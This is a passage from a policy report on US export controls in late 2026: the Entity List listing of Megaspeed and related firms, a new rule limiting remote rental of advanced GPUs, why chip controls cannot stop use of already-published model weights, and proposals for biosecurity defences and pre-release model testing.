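CNA reports that Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia's own ban on Megaspeed. The companies now need a licence to obtain American technology, which Commerce will probably refuse. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critical article on a conservative site. He asked whether the ban had covered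 Megaspeed's subsidiaries, which the government's statement did not address. Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company on the list for months. Commerce acted after two weeks of headlines about an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang. Singapore complained that it had received only limited American help with its own inquiry.

Megaspeed faces no announced criminal charges. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Justice Department has charged seventeen people in six other investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Those charges show that prosecutors can build these cases and that many chips have got through.

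Entity List restrictions don't recover chips that Megaspeed has already bought, but those chips are in buildings where a government can find them. NextShark reports that Malaysia will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven firms. Nobody could give a comparable order about the copies of K3.

### Closing the rental route

On 16 November, a week before the listing, Commerce issued a rule on renting computing power. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a company from China, or another country under an American arms embargo, computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of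 operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, a figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 newer chips.

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need almost eleven years for a 10^26 FLOP training run. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about five months, or run more than forty copies of K3. The rule therefore mainly limits frontier training and leaves Chinese companies plenty of room to use existing models. Spreading the chips over several sites does little to get around the limit, since Commerce adds up the capacity of data centres that share work.

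National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts renting that much capacity to such a customer, even with chips it already owns. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their purchases.

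The rule's legal basis is uncertain. Commerce used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to expand the department's authority under existing law. Commerce now also maintains that the rentals the rule covers have been illegal since 2023, although companies built data centres on the opposite assumption. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and promised countermeasures.

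In the same document, Commerce formally rescinded the Biden administration's rule on the spread of AI, which included the unenforced control on exporting closed weights. The United States has therefore broadened its published rule on access to chips while dropping its control on weights.

### What chip controls miss

Some companies will probably get around the new rule too. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Chinese manufacturers are also improving. Alibaba expects its own chips to reduce the effect of the limits on renting, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). But evasion matters less for chips than for model weights, because anyone who smuggles out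 one copy of the weights can make more. One smuggled server can't train a large model, and a company that needs 29,000 chips has to get most of them past the controls.

Chip controls can't reach smaller models, because these run on home computers' graphics cards, which nobody is going to license. Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so an ability that needs a rack of controlled chips today may need none a year from now.

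Chip controls also do nothing about models that already exist. Even if the United States stopped every shipment tomorrow, people with K3's weights could keep running it on chips they already own and fine-tune it cheaply for new purposes. The controls affect only later models from Chinese developers. They wouldn't limit an American company that published a dangerous model, which is one reason a chip rule can't replace a testing rule.

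### Preparing for the next release

Defenders can still make a published model less useful to attackers by removing the weaknesses that attackers would use it to exploit. For software, this mostly means finding and installing fixes faster. The companies behind Nvidia's letter say open models help because they let many teams look for flaws. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more, and he wants tests to settle the question.

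Whether a six-month lead over open-weight models gives defenders enough time may well depend on the field. It would be enough for browsers, because fixes reach most users within days, but far too short for a vaccine. Amodei worries that a capable model could soon help somebody turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production.

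Biological defences therefore have to be in place before any model with that ability appears. The most useful ones don't require anyone to know the virus in advance. They include cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks, and checks by DNA manufacturers on their customers' orders. They would also help against natural outbreaks and against attackers who don't use a model.

Governments could make these controls easier to apply by getting more warning before weights are published. Outsiders had eleven days to try the hosted version of K3 and prepare before Moonshot published the weights. A rule requiring developers to submit models for testing three months before publication would give software companies time to repair the flaws a model finds in their products. The rule would bind American developers immediately, but applying it to Chinese developers would require Beijing's agreement. Amodei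 thinks agreement may be possible at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.
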